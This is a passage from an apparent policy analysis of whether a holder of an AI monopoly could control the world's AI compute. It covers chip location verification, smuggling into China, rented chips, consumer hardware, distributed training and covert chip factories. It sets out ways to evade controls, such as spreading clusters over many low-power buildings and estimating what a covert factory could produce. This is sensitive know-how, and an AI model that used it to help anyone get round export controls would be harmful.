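| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria |
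|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory software | Software keeps track of the owner's chips | No |
| GPS | Satellite signals give the position | No |
| Network topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest its position | No |
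| Signal timing | Servers measure how long the chip's replies take | Yes |

The other methods all failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. For example, Avellar warns that an owner could stage a video inspection or use AI to fake one.

CSET sees signal timing as the main method and inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. In its simulations, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. Avellar also suggests checking timing first, then using a video or site visit if something looks wrong.

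A monopoly holder acting without anyone's consent would find both methods harder to use. An inspector needs permission to enter, and signal timing works only if the owner keeps the chip connected and lets it reply. If an owner refused, the holder would still know which chips had stopped replying, but chips also stop replying when they break or their owners unplug them, and without access the holder couldn't easily tell why.

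### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out GPUs to use the tool. Nvidia gave no start date, and Voltgrid News found no list of the chips covered.

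This is far from a full registry. The chips involved are probably less than 1 per cent of those in use. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. A state running a covert project would presumably be such an adversary.

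The Chip Security Act, a bill that the US Congress was still considering at the end of November 2026, would require location verification on advanced AI chips. It would help the US find chips but give it no way to switch them off. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, a feature that stops a chip from working outside an approved area. A monopolist could drop that clause, but its customers would then have good reason to look for other suppliers.

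### How many chips smugglers got into China

The US has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so smuggling into China is the best evidence of how many chips get past a government's attempts to control them. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many were newer than the H100, so together they had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's AI compute.

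Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total in two ways and combined the results. The first estimate started with cases reported by prosecutors and journalists, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each probably sold, then added an allowance for chips that bypassed those sellers, which gave about 700,000. This second method follows CNAS (2025), which estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

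The most uncertain number is the share of chip smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Feldgoise says nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. A monopoly holder would have the same difficulty estimating the chance that something escapes its monitoring.

Even the 25 per cent overstates how much smuggling a holder could stop, because Epoch AI counts smuggling that investigators discovered afterwards. Catching a regular smuggler often reveals earlier shipments, and the buyers may already have been using those chips for months.

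Trade statistics provide a partial check for smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but you can't tell from it which servers contained restricted chips.

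### The routes into China

Kondi used public records to count purchases and shipments along these routes. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million, mostly as part of much larger contracts. The records also show 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These sums are far smaller than Epoch AI's estimate, but Kondi thinks they almost certainly understate the problem because they include only chips that the documents name.

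The largest disputed case involves Megaspeed, the importer whose ownership Kondi traced. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told reporters or officials that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

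In December, a year after the audit, McGuire (2026) wrote in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that investigators still had to establish how many chips had gone to which data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the 50,000 chips Nvidia couldn't find are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. A covert project with these chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a month.

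Power requirements can sometimes reveal chip smuggling. A Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 MW of data-centre capacity. Grunewald notes that all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. A registry that compared sales with available power could flag such an order before the servers left the factory.

China's Ministry of State Security set up a working group to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026). A monopoly holder should expect at least as much effort from a state that fears being permanently shut out of advanced AI.

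But the US hasn't tried very hard. Avellar describes BIS as short of money and working with outdated technology, and even the $450 million the government has requested for 2027 wouldn't fully close the gap. Feldgoise says that preventing all smuggling would be impossible, and that BIS aims to break up large smuggling rings. The smuggling figures therefore reflect weak enforcement, and a holder willing to spend far more could probably do much better.

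### Chips that a rival rents

A rival can rent chips where they are instead of smuggling them. Megaspeed installed servers in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither the owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

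Location verification can't detect this, because the chips are where they should be. The holder has to know who is using them, and company records can mislead. McGuire writes that Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singapore company in November 2023, three weeks after the US had tightened its rules against Chinese buyers. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and almost no money. Avellar recommends that exporters search company records for hidden owners before they sell, but notes that these searches don't work as continuous monitoring.

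A US rule issued in November 2026 bans Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the AI chips they are barred from buying. It also requires a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. McGuire thinks the rule closes a major loophole. It is too early to know how many renters will use other companies to hide their identity.

A monopolist might prefer its rivals to rent chips rather than smuggle them. If it controls the data centre, it can cut off a tenant at once, whereas a smuggled chip may work for years. A rival that rents also leaves traces of its work on someone else's machines, although it might finish training and copy out the model's weights before anyone understood what it was doing.

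### What a well-run effort could divert

In AI Futures' scenario *AI 2040*, the US and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence. AI Futures assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, and that the US competently carries out the policies AI Futures recommends, making enforcement much better than today's. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence, so it presumably sees about a 10 per cent chance that China could get more.

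With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the US discovers the project later. All these amounts are far larger than the cluster a rival needs today:

| Chips that escaped or might escape | H100-equivalents | Number of 16,000-chip clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed chips that Nvidia's first audit didn't find | 111,000 | 7 |
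| Smuggled to China by the end of 2025, low estimate | 290,000 | 18 |
| Smuggled to China by the end of 2025, central estimate | 660,000 | 41 |
| AI Futures' estimate for 2029, low end | 200,000 | 12 |
| AI Futures' estimate for 2029, median | 1,500,000 | 94 |
| AI Futures' estimate for 2029, high end | 2,800,000 | 175 |

The estimate is a judgement, and members of the AI Futures team had different intuitions about covert projects. It looks plausible when compared with estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025 alone, about 2 per cent of the world's stock at the end of that year. AI Futures' median for 2029 is 0.75 per cent, so it in effect expects competent enforcement to reduce the diverted share to about a third of its 2025 level. The comparison is rough, because the smuggled chips were spread among many separate buyers, while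 a covert project would have to gather its chips under one organisation.

AI Futures can tolerate a leak of this size because, under its deal, the rest of the world keeps adding chips while the covert project is mostly limited to the chips it diverted at the start. But falling behind doesn't matter if the rival only has to pass the absolute threshold, as with the project beneath a dam, and even the low end of the interval could be more than enough to pass it.

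The estimate applies to a monopolist's situation better than most research on treaties does, because the diversion begins before China has agreed to anything. The word "unambiguous" also matters, because a monopolist could act on only a suspicious gap in the records, which would catch more covert projects but also punish more innocent mistakes.

### If the holder owned the factories

A holder that owned the chip factories would have advantages over BIS. Feldgoise notes that American companies design most AI chips sold abroad but have them made in other countries, which makes it harder for US police to notice diversion or intervene. The holder could count the chips as they were made, put a key in each one, and sell directly to users it had inspected. It could also refuse new chips to any country whose old ones had gone missing, which would give buyers a reason to guard their stock.

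Owning the factories would also remove some of the commercial pressure to overlook suspicious sales. McGuire argues that the Megaspeed affair shows the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that is under US trade restrictions. US rules don't ban sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. A factory owner could have closed that gap by changing its terms of sale.

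The holder of the monopoly would have to prevent smuggling far better than the US has. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's stock. The same share of 200 million H100-equivalents would be 6 million. If the holder cut smuggling a hundredfold, 60,000 would still get through, enough for almost four clusters of 16,000. To keep the total below one cluster, it would need to cut smuggling about 375-fold, and by more as algorithms improved. A registry would also miss any chips that rivals made in their own factories, and those already in use when tracking began.

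The safest policy would be to export no chips and rent out computing from the holder's own territory. The holder would have no resellers to watch, and a rival would have to steal chips from guarded buildings or bribe someone in a factory. But other countries' dependence on the holder would give them a strong reason to build their own chip factories.

If the holder placed chips abroad, even a perfect registry wouldn't stop a government from openly seizing them. A country with one data centre the size of Amazon's New Carlisle site would have more than a million H100-equivalents that its police could seize. The holder might learn of the seizure within minutes, when the inspectors stopped reporting and the chips stopped responding. But with that many chips, the government could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two or three days.

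## Chips already in use and consumer hardware

A registry that starts at the factory misses the installed base, meaning the chips already made and in use when monitoring begins. The monopoly holder would have to register those chips, buy them, seize them or wait for them to break. It would also have to decide what to do about gaming cards, personal computers and phones, which are much weaker than AI chips but number in the billions.

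### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running, assuming new chips take three months to go into service. These totals are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and that it doesn't subtract retired chips.

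The stock has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). If that growth has continued, the total is now about 60 million, and two-thirds of it is less than a year old. A holder that started today would face chips with most of their working lives left.

Monitoring the leading AI companies would cover only a small part of the chips already in use. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google and Meta had large shares, and many other firms around the world had the rest.

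Consumer hardware is harder to add up. The figures for it below are rough, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two or three:

| | Number in use | Power of a typical one, in H100s | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Tens of millions | 1 or more | 60 million |
| Gaming cards | 250 million | 0.04 | 10 million |
| Other personal computers | 1.5 billion | 0.002 | 3 million |
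| Phones | 5 billion | 0.001 | 5 million |

The world's consumer devices have about as much theoretical computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but the devices are far less useful for training because they have little memory and slow connections.

AI chips already in use and consumer devices need different kinds of enforcement. The chips belong to thousands of firms, which have invoices, insurance and large electricity bills. Most of these firms would rather obey a rule than lose their business. Billions of people own the consumer devices, often second-hand and with no record of the sale, so the monopoly's holder would have to watch whole populations to control them.

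### How long AI chips last

If a share a of the chips breaks each year and nobody replaces them, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N(0) × (1 − a)ᵗ

If 10 per cent of the chips are lost each year, a stock of 20 million shrinks to about 7 million in ten years. That is still enough for more than 400 clusters of 16,000 chips, the size a rival needs today.

| Yearly loss | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | First year with fewer than 16,000 |
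|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 million | 7 million | 68 |
| 20% | 6.6 million | 2.1 million | 32 |
| 33% | 2.6 million | 350,000 | 18 |
| 50% | 630,000 | 20,000 | 11 |

People disagree about which row is right. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar argues that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, although their owners spread the cost over five or six in their accounts. One piece of evidence is an unnamed Google architect's view that a GPU in use 60 to 70 per cent of the time lasts one or two years, and three at most. Epoch AI thinks AI hardware generally lasts several years, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

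Meta's experience suggests that chips don't break as fast as the architect thought. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most due to faulty GPUs or memory. Even if every interruption had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 17 per cent of the chips a year. The true loss was surely lower, since many faults go away after a restart. But the run was short, so it is weak evidence of how chips fare in their fifth year.

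The dispute is partly about what "useful" means. Kshirsagar counts a chip's useful life as over when a better chip makes it uneconomic, and notes that Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as an H100. A company with competitors may therefore have to scrap a working chip. A rival that can't buy new chips would keep its old ones until they broke, and could make its supply last longer by running them gently and storing some as spares. The monopoly holder should therefore plan for the rival to lose closer to 10 per cent of its chips than 50.

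### Registering, buying, seizing or waiting

Waiting costs the least, but it only helps if chips disappear faster than the need for them falls. If the compute needed to match today's best models falls by a factor of g each year, the number of such models that the surviving chips could train changes each year by a factor of

g × (1 − a)

If the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year and 10 per cent of existing chips are lost, the effective computing power of the remaining stock grows by a factor of 2.7, so the surviving chips become more dangerous every year. Waiting for the chips to wear out would work only if more than 67 per cent were lost each year. If a ban on research slowed the yearly fall to a factor of 1.2, a loss of 17 per cent would be enough.

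Registering chips is the natural first step, because manufacturers and cloud companies know who bought most of them. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that in January 2026 the US introduced rules requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities, much as banks do. But a government that rejected the monopoly could order its companies not to register.

Buying the chips would be expensive but possible. At Kshirsagar's figure of roughly $30,000 per H100, 20 million would cost $600 billion. Sixty million would cost $1.8 trillion, though probably less, because newer chips are cheaper for the same computing power. The holder wouldn't have to buy its own chips or those of allies it trusted. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up a third of its total, and buying them all would cost only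 about $60 billion. But a state that thinks its independence depends on AI won't sell at the market price, and might not sell at all.

Gun buybacks show what happens when a government tries to collect something its citizens already own. After the Christchurch shootings in 2019, New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns and paid owners about NZ$100 million for roughly 60,000 of them. The country had no register of most guns, and estimates of how many of the banned guns existed ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the scheme may have collected nearly all of them or only a quarter. Australia bought back about 650,000 guns in 1996 and 1997, but Australians imported about a million new ones over the next two decades, mostly of types that were still legal.

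A monopoly holder would be better placed than the organisers of a gun buyback, because sales figures would give it a rough count of the chips and it could stop selling new ones. But it would have to collect a much larger share than any gun buyback does. If it collected 99 per cent of 60 million chips, 600,000 would remain, enough for 37 clusters of 16,000. To leave fewer than 16,000, it would have to collect more than 99.97 per cent. The remaining chips would be less dangerous if they were scattered among many owners, although a state could gather them up.

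Within its own territory, the holder could confiscate chips by law instead of meeting their owners' asking prices. Owners who expected the law could hide some chips before it took effect. Paying well for chips handed in early and punishing anyone caught with one later would probably work better than either measure alone. Seizing chips in another country would require its government's help or the use of force.

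### Training across many machines

A rival normally can't train a model on the leftover AI chips or consumer devices without bringing them together, which limits how much both matter. Chips that train a model together exchange their proposed changes to it after every step, over connections that carry hundreds of gigabits a second, while a home internet connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

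Distributed training means that separate machines train one model while exchanging little data. The best-known method, DiLoCo, works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different data for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments.
3. The sites send each other the total change they have made.
4. Every site applies the average of these changes, and the next round begins.

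Sites can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded them heavily, and carried what it had left out into the next round. This cut the traffic more than 146-fold. Participants computed for 20 minutes, then communicated for 70 seconds, so their chips were working about 94.5 per cent of the time.

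With DiLoCo, each site has to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* notes that a participant in Covenant-72B needed eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, at about $50 an hour. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven stages, so each machine had to hold only one, and compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Their public run used 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, and lasted 40 days while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

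| Run | Parameters | Total compute | Machines | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 112 H100s | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | About 160 B200s | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B, the *Agora* run | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 330, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% of a central H100 cluster's |

Macrocosmos has since trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five US data centres. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* says the training ran at about 65 per cent of a central cluster's speed. It also calls the run the largest decentralised one ever announced, which is true of the model's size. But even at their full theoretical speed, 48 A100s would need about a year to perform as many operations as it took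 to train Covenant-72B.

Covenant-72B did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model. For example, it scored 67.1 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) says it would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks old-fashioned now. Still, its training compute was only about 200 times below 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed to match today's best models falls threefold a year, a run of the same size will be enough to match them in about five years.

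### How far the method can grow

Epoch AI found that the largest distributed training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest ordinary runs had grown about fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, the largest distributed runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the biggest frontier runs. If both trends held, they would catch up in about five and a half years.

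Epoch AI doesn't expect distributed networks to reach the frontier this decade. It thinks slow connections can be overcome, and that the main difficulty is getting enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second at its peak, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that today's distributed networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

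That is little reassurance to the monopoly holder, because a rival may not need to reach the frontier. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 16 months. But a project that recruits volunteers has to advertise, so the holder could find it by joining and then target the organisers.

A state that already has AI chips is a more serious worry. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes volunteer projects from large companies that link several of their own data centres, and a covert project would look more like the companies. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model across separate facilities at ordinary internet speeds, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. If a state spread 16,000 H100s over 100 buildings, each building would draw about 0.2 megawatts, far too little to stand out among ordinary commercial buildings.

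Spreading the chips over more sites makes training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting the training compute 1.5-fold, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as one. By the same rule, 100 sites would need about 2.5 times as much, so the state would have to find 39,000 chips instead of 16,000, or train for about 440 days instead of 180. It would also have more buildings to guard and more staff who might talk. Distributed training makes each site harder to detect but can give the monopoly holder more time to find one.

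### Frontier AI on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card could not train such models. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

Nobody seems to have repeated that measurement in 2026, but other figures give an idea of how things have changed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model of any size, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best proprietary model on 3 December. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. Models like these are too big for one gaming card,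 but NVIDIA (2026) describes running frontier-class models on eight linked desktop machines.

In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that within about 18 months, by late 2027, a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models at the time of the talk. He called this estimate conservative. Open models trail the frontier by a few months, so a single card would trail it by up to two years. That lag may have grown since 2025, but it is still short.

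These trends depend on companies continuing to train large models and give them away. A monopoly holder that stopped companies from doing so would stop new abilities from reaching people's homes this way. But the monopoly would have come too late if a model published before it began were already past the absolute threshold, or passed it after a little more training.

### Whether the rules would reach ordinary devices

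Alexander argued in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) that rules on AI chips needn't affect ordinary devices. He was defending Plan A, a US-China deal proposed by AI Futures. He compared its rules to those for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but leave most people alone.

Alexander's main point is economic. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device doesn't contain one, and hundreds of weak chips are a poor substitute because they have limited memory and slow connections. If combining them made sense, someone would probably be doing it already, given how much companies pay for AI chips. AI Futures estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Alexander thinks even the Chinese government couldn't secretly enlist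 that many.

He accepts that this could change. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, AI Futures would cap production with tradable permits, redesign consumer chips so they couldn't train AI, or do both. At current growth rates, that wouldn't happen until the mid-2030s.

Some commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten were not reassured. One, who described building a home computer from old server parts, asked that any limit rise as technology improves. Another predicted that manufacturers would design chips that fell just outside the rules, that these would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that regulators would respond by widening the rules until they covered nearly everything. Others replied that gaming cards are much worse than AI chips at training, and that a regulator can restrict the specialised design without restricting other chips. One reader had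 looked into renting out a gaming card for AI work and found it would earn only a few dollars a month.

Alexander is probably right about a deal meant to last a decade or so. A permanent monopoly is different, because better algorithms can make ordinary devices dangerous even if no more are made. Five to ten per cent of the world's devices is roughly 300 to 650 million. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a job that takes that many devices today would take between 5,000 and 11,000 in ten years.

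Gaming cards would become a problem sooner. After five years of algorithmic progress at that rate, a rival would need 66 H100s. An RTX 5090 has about a fifth of an H100's computing power, so if a network of them were as efficient as Pluralis-8B, about 520 cards would do the same work and cost $1.3 million. A rival cut off from large experiments would probably progress more slowly, and the efficiency of a small run may not carry over to a larger one. Either would only delay the problem, unless the holder could almost stop algorithmic progress.

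Redesigning consumer chips to be bad at AI is the least intrusive option, and a monopoly holder that controlled the factories could require it. People replace their phones and computers every few years, so most of the old chips would be gone within a decade. But the redesign might not work. Graphics and AI both rely on huge numbers of multiplications and additions, so a chip that is bad at AI may also be bad at graphics. In 2021 Nvidia tried something easier, limiting how fast some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By May 2022, miners had software that removed the limit completely.

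## How long chip factories can remain a point of control

A rival that made its own AI chips wouldn't need to smuggle any, and its chips would never enter the holder's registry. Today the holder could prevent rivals from making chips everywhere except China by controlling a handful of companies. China already makes AI chips in large numbers, although they are worse than Nvidia's. The holder would have to take over or shut China's factories, and then keep every other country from building its own.

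### How an AI chip is made

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across. The factory builds the circuits in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then add or remove material to match the pattern. An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps in about three months.

The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres or more. The best of them, immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to get a sharper pattern.

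An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory on a shared base.

HBM and packaging are chokepoints, like ASML's EUV machines and TSMC's processor factories. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and TSMC dominates packaging.

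ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine is probably the hardest chipmaking machine to copy. Its laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light. Mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre, direct the light. Thousands of other suppliers contribute parts. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV didn't go on sale until 2019.

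Much of TSMC's advantage comes from practice. Many chips made with a new process fail at first, and engineers raise the yield (the share of chips that work) by making wafers, finding the faults and adjusting the machines. IAPS lists this know-how separately from explicit knowledge, which a rival can get through reverse engineering or theft. Getting the practice is also expensive, because a leading factory costs about $20 billion.

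HBM and packaging depend on yield too. If a memory stack has 12 layers and each has a 98 per cent chance of being good, only 78 per cent of the stacks will work. But three companies already make HBM, which suggests it is easier to copy than EUV.

A leading factory is hard to hide because it takes years to build and uses a lot of power and water. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests watching for new factories, and using satellite images and electricity readings to confirm that closed ones stay closed. It is harder to tell what a working factory makes. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes two buildings belonging to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, joined by an overhead track that carries wafers. The US had restricted trade with only one of the buildings, but in practice they were a single factory.

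### What China could make by late 2026

ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The builders included former ASML engineers who worked under fake names and used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025).

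China's prototype extreme UV chip machine had not made any chips by August 2026, as James reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The main difficulty is matching Zeiss's optics.

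In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said used 90 per cent Chinese parts. It produces 15 watts, while ASML's commercial sources produce several hundred. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. The light source is only one part of an EUV machine, and *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the US that export controls are pointless.

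China has made more progress with older technology. Li reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026) that it has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. James puts production at five a year, compared with 130 at ASML, but finds Chinese firms much stronger in making the machines that etch and deposit material.

Domestic chips had 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to April testimony to Congress by Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to make 500,000. In September, Huawei brought its next chip forward by nine months, to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run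 *Global Times*.

The main limit on Chinese chipmakers is manufacturing. SMIC's best process is "7nm-class", a label for how densely it packs circuits, and TSMC's best is several generations ahead. Fifteen Chinese chip companies are competing for SMIC's capacity (Liang and Li, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, 2026). Engineers who took apart a new Huawei phone processor found denser circuits than before but a large remaining gap in efficiency (Lee, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, 2026).

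Chan's testimony cites a *Nikkei* report that Chinese factories aim to raise advanced production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers within one or two years. The testimony gives these as yearly figures, but they are probably monthly, because 20,000 wafers a year would be too few for the chips that Huawei and Cambricon planned. SemiAnalysis says Huawei is also building its own factories, which could together make more than SMIC.

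Memory is another weak point. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early 2025, reports that Huawei's AI chips depended entirely on Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that Huawei had six months to stockpile it before a US ban took effect. The Chinese firm CXMT began mass-producing a new generation of memory in September 2026, but the products it announced were memory for ordinary devices, not HBM.

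Huawei's 750,000 chips amount to less than 1 per cent of the computing power that its US competitors produce, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's researchers found an older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C, performed 60 per cent as well as an H100. If the new chips are about as good, 750,000 of them equal 450,000 H100s, enough for 28 of the 16,000-chip clusters that a rival needs. The chokepoints therefore still work against China if a rival has to overtake the holder, but they have already failed if it only has to build one dangerous AI.

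### What a covert factory could produce

Without EUV, SMIC prints its finest layers in several passes with DUV machines, a method called multi-patterning. Each extra pass adds cost and raises the risk of defects. Rhodium Group notes that TSMC and Samsung made 7nm chips this way before they switched to EUV. It also cites a report that SMIC had raised the yield of Huawei's AI chips from 20 to 40 per cent in a year.

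These figures allow a rough estimate of what a covert factory could make. A 910C contains two large processors, and a wafer has room for about 80 of them. At a yield of 40 per cent, each wafer gives

80 × 0.4 ÷ 2 × 0.6 ≈ 10 H100-equivalents

A cluster of 16,000 H100-equivalents would therefore take about 1,600 wafers. Large factories make tens of thousands of wafers a month.

| Type of chip | Yield | H100-equivalents per wafer | Yearly output at 100 wafers a month | Yearly output at 1,000 wafers a month |
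|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7nm-class, like Huawei's 910C | 40% | 10 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| 7nm-class, like Huawei's 910C | 20% | 5 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 12nm-class, like Nvidia's V100 of 2017 | 60% (assumed) | 5 | 6,000 | 60,000 |

These figures are probably too high for a covert factory, which would have less practice than SMIC and would lose some chips in packaging. It would also need HBM. Still, even 100 wafers a month might be enough for a 16,000-chip cluster within a few years. Older chips would make the data centre easier to find, because V100s use about three and a half times as much electricity as H100s for the same work. A site that would need 25 megawatts with H100s would need about 85 with V100s.

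The factory itself might not use much power. TSMC uses very roughly two megawatt-hours per wafer. At that efficiency, a plant making 1,000 wafers a month would need about 3 megawatts, though in practice it might need several times that.

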